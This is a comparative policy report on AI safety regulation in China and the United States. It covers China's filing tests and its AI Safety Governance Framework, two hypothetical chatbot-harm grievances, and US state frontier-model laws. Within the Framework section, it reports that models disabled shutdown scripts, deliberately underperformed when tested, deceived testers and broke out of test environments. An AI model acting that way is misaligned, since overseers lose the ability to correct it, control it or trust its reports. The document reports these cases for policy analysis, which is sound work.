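# AI safety policy priorities in China and the United States, and how disputes over AI become public

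## What "AI safety" means in each country and how a complaint becomes public

AI safety policy is the set of laws, technical standards, tests and enforcement that a government uses to try to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. China and the United States are home to most of the companies that build the most capable systems, and officials in both countries use many of the same terms, such as safety, risk, accountability and human control. But the countries differ over which harms come first and when the state steps in. They also differ in how people outside a company learn that something has gone wrong.

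American newspapers and court records tend to present AI harm as a dispute between named parties. Far fewer such disputes become public in China. In the June 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, a monthly AI digest by the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, the United States section lists a suit by Florida's attorney general against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The China section lists new standards projects, ministry guidance, and police notices about people who had used AI to spread rumours. One issue is weak evidence, but Chinese researchers have also turned to American material. *我们还是理性人吗？* ("Are we still rational people?"), a Fudan University report on AI companions (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2026), focuses on the United States and introduces it through two lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers, Garcia v. Character.AI and Raine v. OpenAI.

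China also regulates AI more heavily before release. A Chinese company must complete a filing, which is a registration and review, before it offers a generative AI service to the public. The US federal government relies on voluntary cooperation with developers, according to Caixin Global. China's checks may prevent injuries, or injuries may happen but reach a court record, a newspaper or a legislator less often. Weighing these explanations requires knowing what each government counts as a safety problem and where an injured person's complaint goes.

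### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word anquan (安全) covers both "safety" and "security." The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* uses "safety" for the risk that something fails by itself, as in aviation, and "security" for the risk of an attack. Translators therefore have to choose how to render anquan. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, uses "safety/security" wherever the context leaves the meaning open, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* uses the same form in the heading of a translated report.

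Anquan has a broad meaning. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting at which Communist Party leaders set economic and social policy for about five years, called for a system to supervise AI anquan. Sheehan pointed out that the clause comes after food and drug safety and the control of biological hazards, in a passage about disasters and emergencies. In that context, anquan means something close to preventing large accidents. By contrast, the 2023 Interim Measures, China's main rules for chatbots, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion of state power, damages the national image, or undermines national unity and social stability, according to a summary by the Jamestown Foundation, a US research organisation.

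Article 1 of the rules on AI companions that took effect on 15 July 2026 lists their purposes in a single sentence: the healthy development of such services, national security, the public interest, and the lawful rights of citizens and organisations (from the Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). So when a Chinese regulator finds an anquan problem in a chatbot, the problem may be that the chatbot encourages a child to self-harm, leaks personal data, or describes a democratisation process in Taiwan.

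Analysts disagree about which of these comes first. Alex Colville argued in 2025 that political security does, in a piece for the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language. His main evidence is a standard that names 31 risks for developers to guard against, with violations of core socialist values at the top. One set of sample test questions, written with help from a body involved in drafting the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. In an interview with the China Media Project, Sheehan agreed that the Party's talk of AI safety used to be mostly about ideology, political stability and content, but argued that from 2024 the term also covered catastrophic risk in some documents.

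Colville and Sheehan disagree less than they seem to, because they are looking at different kinds of text. Colville's standard describes what a company must test before it can launch a product. Sheehan's examples are statements of direction, which a company can comply with for years without changing anything.

The catastrophic sense has since gained ground, though unevenly. In September 2025, TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The first version, published a year earlier, had already listed loss of control, meaning people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system, as a future risk. Version 2.0 kept the older focus on information content but gave more weight to loss of control and to the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. *How China Views AI Risks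 and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) interprets this as a sign of growing concern among technical experts and policy advisers. A large state-affiliated think tank then ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it judged the danger unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. By September 2026, the newsletter was reporting that the country's AI regulator had also flagged the risk.

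Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure the difference between the countries using official policy texts from 2023 to 2025. They scored how strongly other terms clustered around "safety" or anquan within a sliding window of 15 words or terms. Anquan was most closely associated with "stability" (0.242), just ahead of "evaluation" (0.226) and "rights and interests" (0.225). In the American texts, "safety" was most closely associated with "robustness" (0.383), then "reliability" (0.342). They concluded that the governments regulate different things under the same name.

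The evidence for the American half of that finding is weak. "Robustness" appeared in only 15 windows, 14 of them shared with "safety", and a single use of the word could produce that count. The American texts also included Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The evidence for the Chinese half is stronger, with 135 windows for "stability", but the lead over "rights and interests" is small. That small lead fits a Chinese sense of "safety" that covers several concerns better than one limited to social order.

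American officials have no word as broad as anquan, and separate offices handle the separate concerns. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the state attorneys general treat products that deceive or injure their users as a consumer protection matter. Whether a model could help hostile hackers is a national security question. Specialists in the West have often used "AI safety" to mean catastrophic risk, the possibility that very capable systems cause mass casualties or escape human control. Names also change with the politics. The federal centre that tests advanced models began as the US AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An American parent whose child a chatbot has harmed is a consumer with a claim, while in China the same parent has an anquan complaint, which goes to a regulator that also pursues rumours about the army. *China cracks down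 on AI-generated false military information* (Jiang, 2026) reported that in June 2026 this regulator punished accounts for AI-made military falsehoods, citing damage to the military's image among other grounds.

### Who makes the rules

In China, the Party leadership sets the direction. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that China would stay committed to open-source AI, and he gave more attention to regulation and ethics than before, according to Sinica, a podcast and newsletter on China. The Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body of about two dozen members, called for a better system of AI governance the same month, as Merits & Tree noted.

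The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) turns that direction into rules and enforces them. It runs the filing system, orders security assessments and leads campaigns against unlawful content. It is as much a Party body as a state one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a July 2026 map of AI authority in both countries, places it under the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Propaganda Department. The industry ministry promotes AI and helps write technical standards and ethics rules. The police handle AI fraud and deepfake crime, and the market regulator handles consumer protection and unfair competition.

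TC260 writes the detailed standards. Many are only recommended, but regulators use them to judge whether a company complies, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a lawyers' guide from August 2026. In May 2026 TC260's AI safety group discussed 16 proposed national standards in front of more than 200 organisations, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). In 2025 the CAC was in no hurry to issue binding rules and kept its influence through TC260's yearly framework, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, but in April 2026 it and four other agencies issued the binding rules on companions.

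China's legislature has not passed a general AI law, and nobody had published an official draft by August 2026, although the State Council, the central government's cabinet, had promised in May to speed up the work. The Supreme People's Court partly fills the gap by issuing interpretations of existing statutes that lower courts must follow and by publishing selected judgments. University scholars also have more influence than their counterparts in Washington because they staff the government's advisory bodies. Sheehan contrasts this with the dominance of company executives in American debates.

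In the United States, a White House executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most advanced models before release, so that security agencies can test the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Participation is voluntary, but Congress could make such testing compulsory. It could also override state law, summon witnesses and demand documents. So far the federal government has relied mostly on law that existed before generative AI, as a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* observed in June 2026. The FTC enforces one of those older laws, a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and can order companies to hand over information without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

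CAISI, in the Commerce Department, has more experience testing commercial models than any other part of the government, through voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. It cannot license a model or stop its release. In June 2026 officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its test results while agencies carried out the new order. Asia Society finds the same weakness in both governments, an "expertise-authority gap" in which the people able to examine a model are not the people with the authority to block it.

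State governments have moved faster than the federal government. Many of them regulate chatbots used by minors or for mental health, and California and New York require safety plans from developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. The governor of Illinois signed an AI safety act in July 2026. State attorneys general can sue companies on the public's behalf, as Florida's did. Courts also make law, because an appeals court's ruling binds the judges below it. When a new product injures someone and no statute covers it, a judge may be the first official to decide what the company owed the victim.

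### One grievance in the United States

In a hypothetical case, a 15-year-old boy spends months talking to a companion chatbot that plays his girlfriend. He drops his friends, stops going to school and injures himself. His mother finds the conversations on his phone and blames the company.

In the United States she would probably start with a lawyer, and she would not need savings to hire one. Injury lawyers commonly work for a contingency fee, often about a third of whatever the client recovers, and get nothing if the client loses. They therefore screen cases before taking them, and will want the chat logs, the medical records, a defendant able to pay, and a legal ground for the claim.

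The ground may be a statute with a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue under the statute as well as the state. Legislators often leave this out, and then only an attorney general or an agency can enforce the statute. The mother can still use older, judge-made law to argue that the company was careless (negligence) or that it sold a badly designed product (product liability), as American parents already do in lawsuits over the deaths of chatbot users.

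Her lawyer then files a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit in the United States. He writes it to persuade, so it will quote the worst passages of the chat logs and make untested allegations. Court rules let the family give the boy's initials instead of his name. The complaint normally becomes a public record at once, so reporters can read it the same day. In most states the law protects a fair report of a court filing even if the allegations later turn out to be false. The first news stories therefore give the mother's account, before the company has filed an answer.

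The company will usually ask the judge to dismiss the claim. It may also ask for private arbitration under its terms of use, and if the judge agrees, the rest of the dispute stays out of the public record.

If the claim survives, discovery begins, and each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony. The mother's lawyer can demand internal test results, engineers' messages about under-age users and records of earlier complaints, and can question managers under oath. Judges often let companies mark such material confidential, so at this stage the lawyers know more than the public. Documents become public later, when one side attaches them to a motion or shows them at trial.

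If other families have filed similar suits, judges can order consolidated litigation, in which one judge handles the early stages the suits share, especially discovery. In the federal system, a panel of judges can move cases from across the country to a single court for this purpose. Each family keeps its own claim, while their lawyers split the costs and work from the same documents.

Either side can offer a settlement at any point, and the terms are usually secret, though the complaint stays on file. If they don't settle, the mother can ask for a jury of ordinary citizens, who hear the evidence in open court, decide whether the company is liable and, if it is, set the damages.

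She can also go outside the courts by writing to the FTC or her state's attorney general, and a legislator may invite her to testify at a hearing. This attention can start an inquiry that one family could not start alone. After reports that teenagers had talked with AI companions shortly before dying by suicide, the FTC ordered seven chatbot companies to explain how they assess the effects on children, Feiner reported in *FTC orders AI companies to hand over info about chatbots’ impact*. The Virginia legislature's technology commission, JCOTS, studied the same subject and made its August report, *AI Chatbots* (2026), public.

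### The same grievance in China

In China the mother would most likely start with the complaint button in the app, since providers of generative AI must run a complaint system. Platforms received 18.4 million of the 19.5 million reports of illegal or harmful online content in August 2025, and the CAC's own reporting centre received 426,000, according to Xinhua's *今年8月全国受理网络违法和不良信息举报1946.4万件* (2025). GMT8 Press' *In April of this year, a total of 16.861 million reports* (2026) gives similar proportions. The totals include pornography, gambling and rumours, with no separate figure for AI.

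If the company does not satisfy her, she can call the CAC's hotline, 12377, or report through its website or its Weibo or WeChat account. Since June 2026 the centre has had a dedicated AI channel covering 14 types of violation, according to MLex's *Chinese regulator launches reporting portal for AI-linked violations* (2026). The list that GMT8 Press carried includes weak content filtering, failure to complete the filing, and violating the rights of minors, which covers her report. Officials then decide what happens. The hotline cannot award her compensation, and it keeps no public docket where a reporter might find her case.

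Officials may call the company's managers to a meeting, known as a regulatory summons (约谈, yuetan), to tell them what is wrong and demand that they correct it. Officials can impose formal penalties if the managers do not comply. The mother does not take part, and the regulator chooses whether to announce the meeting.

Her report may also feed a wider campaign. According to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), the CAC began a four-month drive against the misuse of AI on 30 April 2026, with violations of minors' rights among its targets. In July the CAC announced that it had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase, according to Merits & Tree. Digital Policy Alert (2026) names Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek among the companies involved. Such a total would count the boy's chatbot but would not make his case public.

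The mother can also sue, but the court must first accept the case (立案, li'an). A division of the court examines the papers and decides whether to list the case. Since a 2015 reform, the court must register any suit that meets the legal conditions: a plaintiff with a direct stake, an identifiable defendant, a specific claim with supporting facts, and the right court. It has seven days to decide. If it refuses, it must give a written ruling, which she can appeal. Her statement of claim goes to the court and the company, and reporters have no general right to read it.

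Around this time the court will often suggest mediation, in which a judge or outside mediator helps the two sides settle. Both must consent, and mediation can take place before the court accepts the case or at any point before judgment. Once the court confirms the agreement, the complainant can enforce it like a judgment. Courts usually do not publish these agreements.

If she refuses to mediate, she will probably have to prove that the company was at fault. In a case about a chatbot's false statement, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated generative AI as a service rather than a product and applied fault-based liability, according to Legal 500. The new companion rules would help her because they forbid companies to offer minors a virtual partner. Chinese procedure has no discovery stage, so she relies on the evidence she has, mainly her son's chat logs, though she can ask the judge to order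 the company to produce a particular document. Professional judges decide the case, sometimes with lay assessors, and there is no civil jury.

At any point in this process, the mother can also post her story on Weibo or Xiaohongshu, two large social networks. If enough people share it, it becomes a trending topic, journalists may cover it, and officials have a reason to respond quickly. But the platform can delete the post, under its own rules or on official instruction, leaving a record of her complaint only at the offices where she filed it.

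Journalists at Chinese state media can raise a problem themselves. Huanqiu's *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务* republished a People's Daily commentary on the rules for AI companion apps. The commentary cited media investigations that had found the apps' "minors' modes" easy to get around. Official warnings can also trend on social media. A Ministry of State Security guide to the risks of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent (a system that acts through software tools), passed a million views on Xiaohongshu, according to AI Safety in China.

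An authority may also publish the case itself. A typical case (典型案例) is a judgment that a Chinese court selects and publishes to guide other courts and the public. The Supreme People's Court has published one about a dispute over a cloned voice. Police and regulators use the same label for penalties they want to publicize, and in June 2026 police in Shanxi province released five such cases about AI-made rumours. The published version is usually a short summary that omits the parties' names and gives the main facts and the lesson the authority draws from them. If the mother wins, other parents may read about her son's case in such a summary months after the judgment.

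## China's pre-release filing system and its AI Safety Governance Framework

In China, the maker of a public chatbot must generally clear a state review before releasing it. This requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. The measures cover any service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If the service has "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation", the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. Regulators had used that phrase since 2018 for forums, live-streaming and other services that reach many people at once, and in practice it covers nearly every public chatbot.

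A company that uses a model only for its own staff has no such duty, and neither does a laboratory that trains a model without offering it to the public. The CAC's first draft, from April 2023, lacked this exemption and required providers to keep generated content "true and accurate", which no language model can guarantee. After companies and scholars objected, the CAC added the exemption and softened the accuracy requirement.

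The provider first tests its own model or pays a testing firm to do it. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its user agreement, the rules its data labellers follow, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions. Provincial officials review the documents and question the model themselves, then pass the file to the national CAC, which makes the final decision and publishes the service's name. An app that runs on a model someone else has already filed goes through a lighter procedure called registration. A filing is formally a notice to the authorities, not a licence, but a provider cannot open its service until the filing is complete.

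By the CAC's counts, 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025, not including registered apps. The technical standard behind the review supports the view of Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the US think tank New America, who wrote in the Financial Times in November 2026 that the review's main aim is to check whether models comply with Chinese content controls.

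### What the tests measure

TC260 published that standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, in February 2024, and a national version took effect in November 2025. The 2024 text lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers eight violations of core socialist values, such as separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, and violent or obscene material. The second covers nine forms of discrimination. The other three cover five commercial offences, such as leaking trade secrets, seven infringements of other people's rights, and two kinds of inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medical advice.

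The provider must build three banks of questions and draw a random sample from each. It must also check samples of its training data.

| What the provider tests | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
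| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, checked by hand | (all training data) | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |

The third bank of questions is meant to stop a company from passing by making its model refuse anything sensitive. The questions cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups, customs and revolutionary heroes, and the model has to answer nearly all of them. The provider therefore has to build a chatbot that discusses the political system acceptably, which is harder than building one that refuses to discuss it.

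The standard also requires at least 50 questions in the main bank for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for every other risk. At those minimums, 850 of the 1,130 questions tied to a named risk concern core socialist values or discrimination. The refusal bank covers only those two groups. A chatbot that encouraged a teenager to injure himself would fall under harm to physical or mental health, which is listed among infringements of other people's rights and requires at least 20 questions.

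None of the scored tests measures whether a model can break into a computer network or whether it will resist being switched off. In a general passage, the drafters asked providers to watch for AI that deceives people or copies itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological weapons, but they attached no test questions or pass mark. The filing system was built mainly to keep public chatbots from producing forbidden content at scale. It also catches some ordinary harms, such as leaked personal data and insults to minorities, but it samples single answers, so officials would learn little from it about what happens over months of conversation.

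### The Framework from 2024 to 2026

The AI Safety Governance Framework lists risks and suggests countermeasures. Unlike the filing system, it has no pass or fail result for companies. TC260 has revised it every September, so the three versions give a fair record of how official concerns have widened.

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in version 1.0 of the Framework, TC260 could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, replicate, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. In version 2.0, the drafters added a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence as the start of that sequence, and made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of the Framework's principles. According to an expert commentary later published on the CAC's website, the principle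 referred to threats to human survival. Version 2.0 also covered a more immediate danger, users' emotional dependence on humanlike AI.

TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. The CAC's data and technology centre and the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies helped draft it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The published volume contains the full text in both Chinese and English, so TC260 evidently wanted foreign readers too.

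TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides AI risks into three types. Inherent risks come from defects in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. Application risks come from how people use or misuse AI. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, the environment and ethics, up to AI escaping human control.

The biggest change is in how the Framework classifies uncontrolled behaviour. The 2024 version treated it as a future scenario. The 2026 version also lists it among the inherent defects of present models, which may take permissions they were not given, deceive their testers, hide their real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A boxed passage cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately underperformed when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. Thorbecke (2026), in *The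 AI arms race has a new front*, credits version 3.0 with adding loss of control to the Framework. The 2024 version already included it, but the evidence offered for the danger is new.

TC260 now gives AI agents their own risk category, which includes stolen or excessive permissions, misread goals, poisoned tools and corrupted memory. Robots also have their own category, which includes injury, emotional dependence and manipulation, and failures that spread through a fleet. A third new concern is AI's effect on cybersecurity, because unskilled attackers can now give orders in plain language and an agent with a legitimate task may start an attack on its own. The preface also raises the question of whether people will be able to predict and control the speed and direction of progress in AI that improves itself.

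Version 3.0 also gives practical advice. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, compares its appendix on agents to personnel management: each agent gets an identity and the fewest permissions it needs, a human approves its high-risk operations, and its owner revokes its credentials when it is taken out of service. The commentary also describes a five-grade risk scale and a regulatory sandbox, where participants can test new products under supervision and, under certain conditions, avoid liability. It cites Wen Yuheng, a law professor, who sees a progression from technical and application risks in 1.0, through employment and ethics in 2.0, to machines that carry out tasks in 3.0.

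The Framework also retains older concerns. According to OhmyNews, it lists illegal information that threatens ideological security, cognitive warfare (attempts to manipulate how a population thinks), damage to cultural diversity, and the "information cocoon" that recommendation algorithms can create around a user. TC260 also classes the export controls of "individual countries" as an inherent safety risk because they can cut off the supply of chips and software, which an American reader would call a trade policy issue. The drafters still describe promoting innovation as the first priority, and controlling risk as the starting point and goal of governance.

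The second document of that September dealt with extreme risks in more depth. Sacks describes a CAC-linked report on frontier AI risks that readers could easily mistake for an American or European safety memo. The risks it covers range from attacks on energy, transport and health infrastructure to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI. It recommends measures including evaluation before deployment, monitoring and verification. Sacks presents it as a complement to the Framework. She does not say who wrote it or mention any duty it places on companies, and a report of this kind has no legal force unless a regulator turns it into rules.

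### The state security minister's list

On 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released version 3.0, State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an article on AI in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), the CAC's magazine. The order in which he lists AI's risks reflects his ministry's responsibility for civilian intelligence and counter-espionage. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* quotes the article at length.

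The first risk Chen listed is to political security. He wrote that hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated fake accounts to mass-produce political rumours and stir up antagonism, and that this directly threatens China's political system and ideology. The second is cyberattack, for which he named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The third is Chinese people leaking secrets by entering sensitive material into foreign AI products. The fourth is technological monopoly, by which he means American export controls and blacklists. The sixth is the use of AI in war, and his example is the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

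Chen's fifth risk, the strain on social governance, comes closest to the technical failures the Framework covers. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026), it includes opaque algorithms, poisoned data and the difficulty of deciding who is responsible for an automated decision. Chen did not list a model escaping its operators' control as a separate risk. In almost all of his examples, the danger is a person or a foreign state using a powerful tool. He called for an AI safety supervision platform and regular guides to prevention, under the Party's overall leadership.

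Chen and the technical committee both combine concerns about political control and safety. Their lists both include cognitive warfare, export controls and cyberattacks. Wang Lihong, a CAC official, also mixed the two concerns in the five challenges she described at a press conference on 1 September. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* lists them as technical flaws, frontier models that had broken into real systems during tests, agents, misuse and "technological hegemony".

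Observers have drawn opposite conclusions from this mixture. OhmyNews wrote that Americans fear technology that escapes human control, whereas Chinese officials fear technology that escapes the order of state and society. The researcher Gabriel Wagner told the Guardian that Chinese official views have more in common with those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, than people assume, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, said in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that the difference is one of framing and priority.

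Tse's account fits the documents best. Version 3.0 of the Framework describes machines that resist shutdown in much the same terms as American laboratories do, so OhmyNews draws the distinction too sharply. But the Framework is only one of several Chinese views of AI risk, and Chen's article shows that a powerful ministry can write about AI risk at length and barely mention such machines. Thorbecke gives a reason to expect the two concerns to converge, because a party preoccupied with control has little to gain from autonomous machines that threaten its power.

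### What binds a company and what only advises it

Most of what Chinese authorities have written about extreme AI risks is in non-binding documents, while the binding rules deal mainly with content, data and users.

| Text | In force or published | Legal force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Binding agency rules | Public services: content, training data, complaints, filing |
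| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Binding, with a mandatory technical standard | Visible and hidden marks on AI-generated content |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Statute | One article on AI, which commits the state to support research and strengthen risk monitoring |
| Rules on AI companions | July 2026 | Binding agency rules | Emotional harm, minors |
| *Basic Security Requirements* | February 2024; national standard since November 2025 | Recommended, but the filing depends on it | The 31 risks |
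| Policy on AI agents | May 2026 | Policy document | "Operational loss of control", human decision-making authority |
| Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Advisory | All risks, including loss of control |
| Frontier-risk report | September 2026 | Advisory | Infrastructure attacks, superintelligent AI |

The Cybersecurity Law outranks everything else in the table. Its amendment raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious breaches of network security or content duties. The new article on AI is addressed to the state and sets no tests or thresholds for developers.

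The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025 around the time of the AI summit in Paris, discusses extreme risks with foreign experts. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and has no say over whether a model may launch. Its members present it abroad as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes.

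The CAC, the state economic planner and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents in May 2026. It is the closest thing China has to an operating rule on loss of control. According to The Standard, developers are to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users are to keep the final decision.

### The enforcement gap

A provider could complete the filing without doing anything about deceptive or power-seeking models, because no scored test covers them. The filing also comes just before a public launch, while the incidents in TC260's boxed passage happened during internal testing, which the Interim Measures exempt. A model could therefore escape from a Chinese laboratory without its developer having broken any filing rule.

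People inside the Chinese system have made related criticisms. In Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026), Hu Naying, a deputy director for safety governance at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, wrote that methods for evaluating models during development, measuring high-risk autonomy and monitoring systems after release were still incomplete. She added that one-off tests miss what changes when a model gets an update, new tools or wider permissions. In CAICT's own tests, frontier models had attacked real systems under certain conditions, reproducing some of the reported behaviour, but she cautioned that this did not prove AI was generally out of control. To keep safety requirements from remaining "on paper", she recommended measures including graded risk management from research through operation, clear responsibility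 for dangerous training and testing, and independent tests before the release of highly autonomous models.

Company practice suggests that advice alone has had modest effects. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, which found that developers published a safety report for only 3.6% of them. She also sees a recent change. Tencent published an 81-page system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, that included frontier-risk tests by outside evaluators, and DeepSeek commissioned a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Both steps were voluntary, and a company under commercial pressure can stop taking them. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories withhold the details of their internal safety tests. The 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents require them to report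 serious cases to the authorities, but not to the public.

Defenders of the Chinese approach reply that advisory texts in China often lead to binding ones, and there is good evidence for this. TC260 published voluntary guidance on labelling AI-generated content in August 2023, and labelling became compulsory two years later. Version 2.0 of the Framework mentioned emotional dependence in September 2025, and the CAC and its partner agencies issued binding rules on AI companions the following April. Agents may be next, since China began drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety after the May policy. Unlike a recommended standard, it would have the force of law, and Tse told Reuters it would be the first in the world.

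But the order is not fixed. Officials wanted control over chatbots quickly, so they issued the Interim Measures in July 2023 and the standard for testing compliance seven months later. Loss of control, by contrast, entered the Framework in September 2024, and two years later no binding rule requires developers to test for it. The precedents also concern things that officials can inspect in a finished product, such as a missing label or a virtual girlfriend offered to a minor. Testing an unreleased model for deception is harder, and Hu's account suggests that Chinese evaluators do not yet have the methods. The defenders' argument is therefore persuasive for agents on the market but much weaker for unreleased models. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, doubted that either government was ready for a real loss-of-control incident, according to The News International.

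A general AI law could settle the matter, and China has been working towards one for years. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law, but the 2025 plan replaced it with a looser reference to AI legislation. Scholars have meanwhile published their own drafts. The authorities have preferred to regulate one application at a time, starting with a register of recommendation algorithms in 2022. This let them act quickly on chatbots and labelling without deciding what to require of the whole industry. But agencies such as the CAC can create only minor penalties on their own authority, so the Interim Measures rely on the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes for heavier ones. None of those statutes makes it an offence to train a dangerous model carelessly.

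Pressure for a statute grew during 2026. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader legislation, The Straits Times reported. According to Sacks, academics with links to the government proposed that AI providers be required to prove they were not responsible for a harm. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI代理被指首现“失控”行为 官方提守牢AI安全底线* reported that Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting on 16 October that called for different measures by industry and level of risk, and for holding the "bottom line" of AI safety. By the start of December, Thorbecke wrote, officials had announced plans for legislation on the full life cycle of AI. Taken literally, that includes training and internal testing, which the CAC chose to leave out in 2023.

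## American state laws on frontier models and the fight over federal preemption

California, New York and Illinois have written rules for developing AI models, a stage that the CAC exempted in 2023. Their laws apply to companies that train the largest models, and some duties cover models that the public never uses. Congress has passed no comparable law, and the Trump administration has spent a year seeking preemption, in which federal law would displace state AI laws.

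### What the three laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, from July 2026, takes effect in stages, with registration in January 2027 and published safety plans and audits in January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the three laws share one core template.

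Under that template, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such a model and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. When a federal bill adopted these thresholds in June 2026, Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, expected them to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

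All three laws address "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

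A large developer must publish a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework. The plan explains how the company decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of models it uses only in-house. The company, not the legislature, chooses the thresholds and safeguards, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company departs from them.

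With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. It can do this on the day of release, so there is no waiting period. About every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of models. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

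The California, New York and Illinois acts differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and protection for employees. Their texts are in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), which reprints California's law; the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
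| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Who can seek that penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
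| Private right of action | Only for employees who suffer retaliation | None | None |

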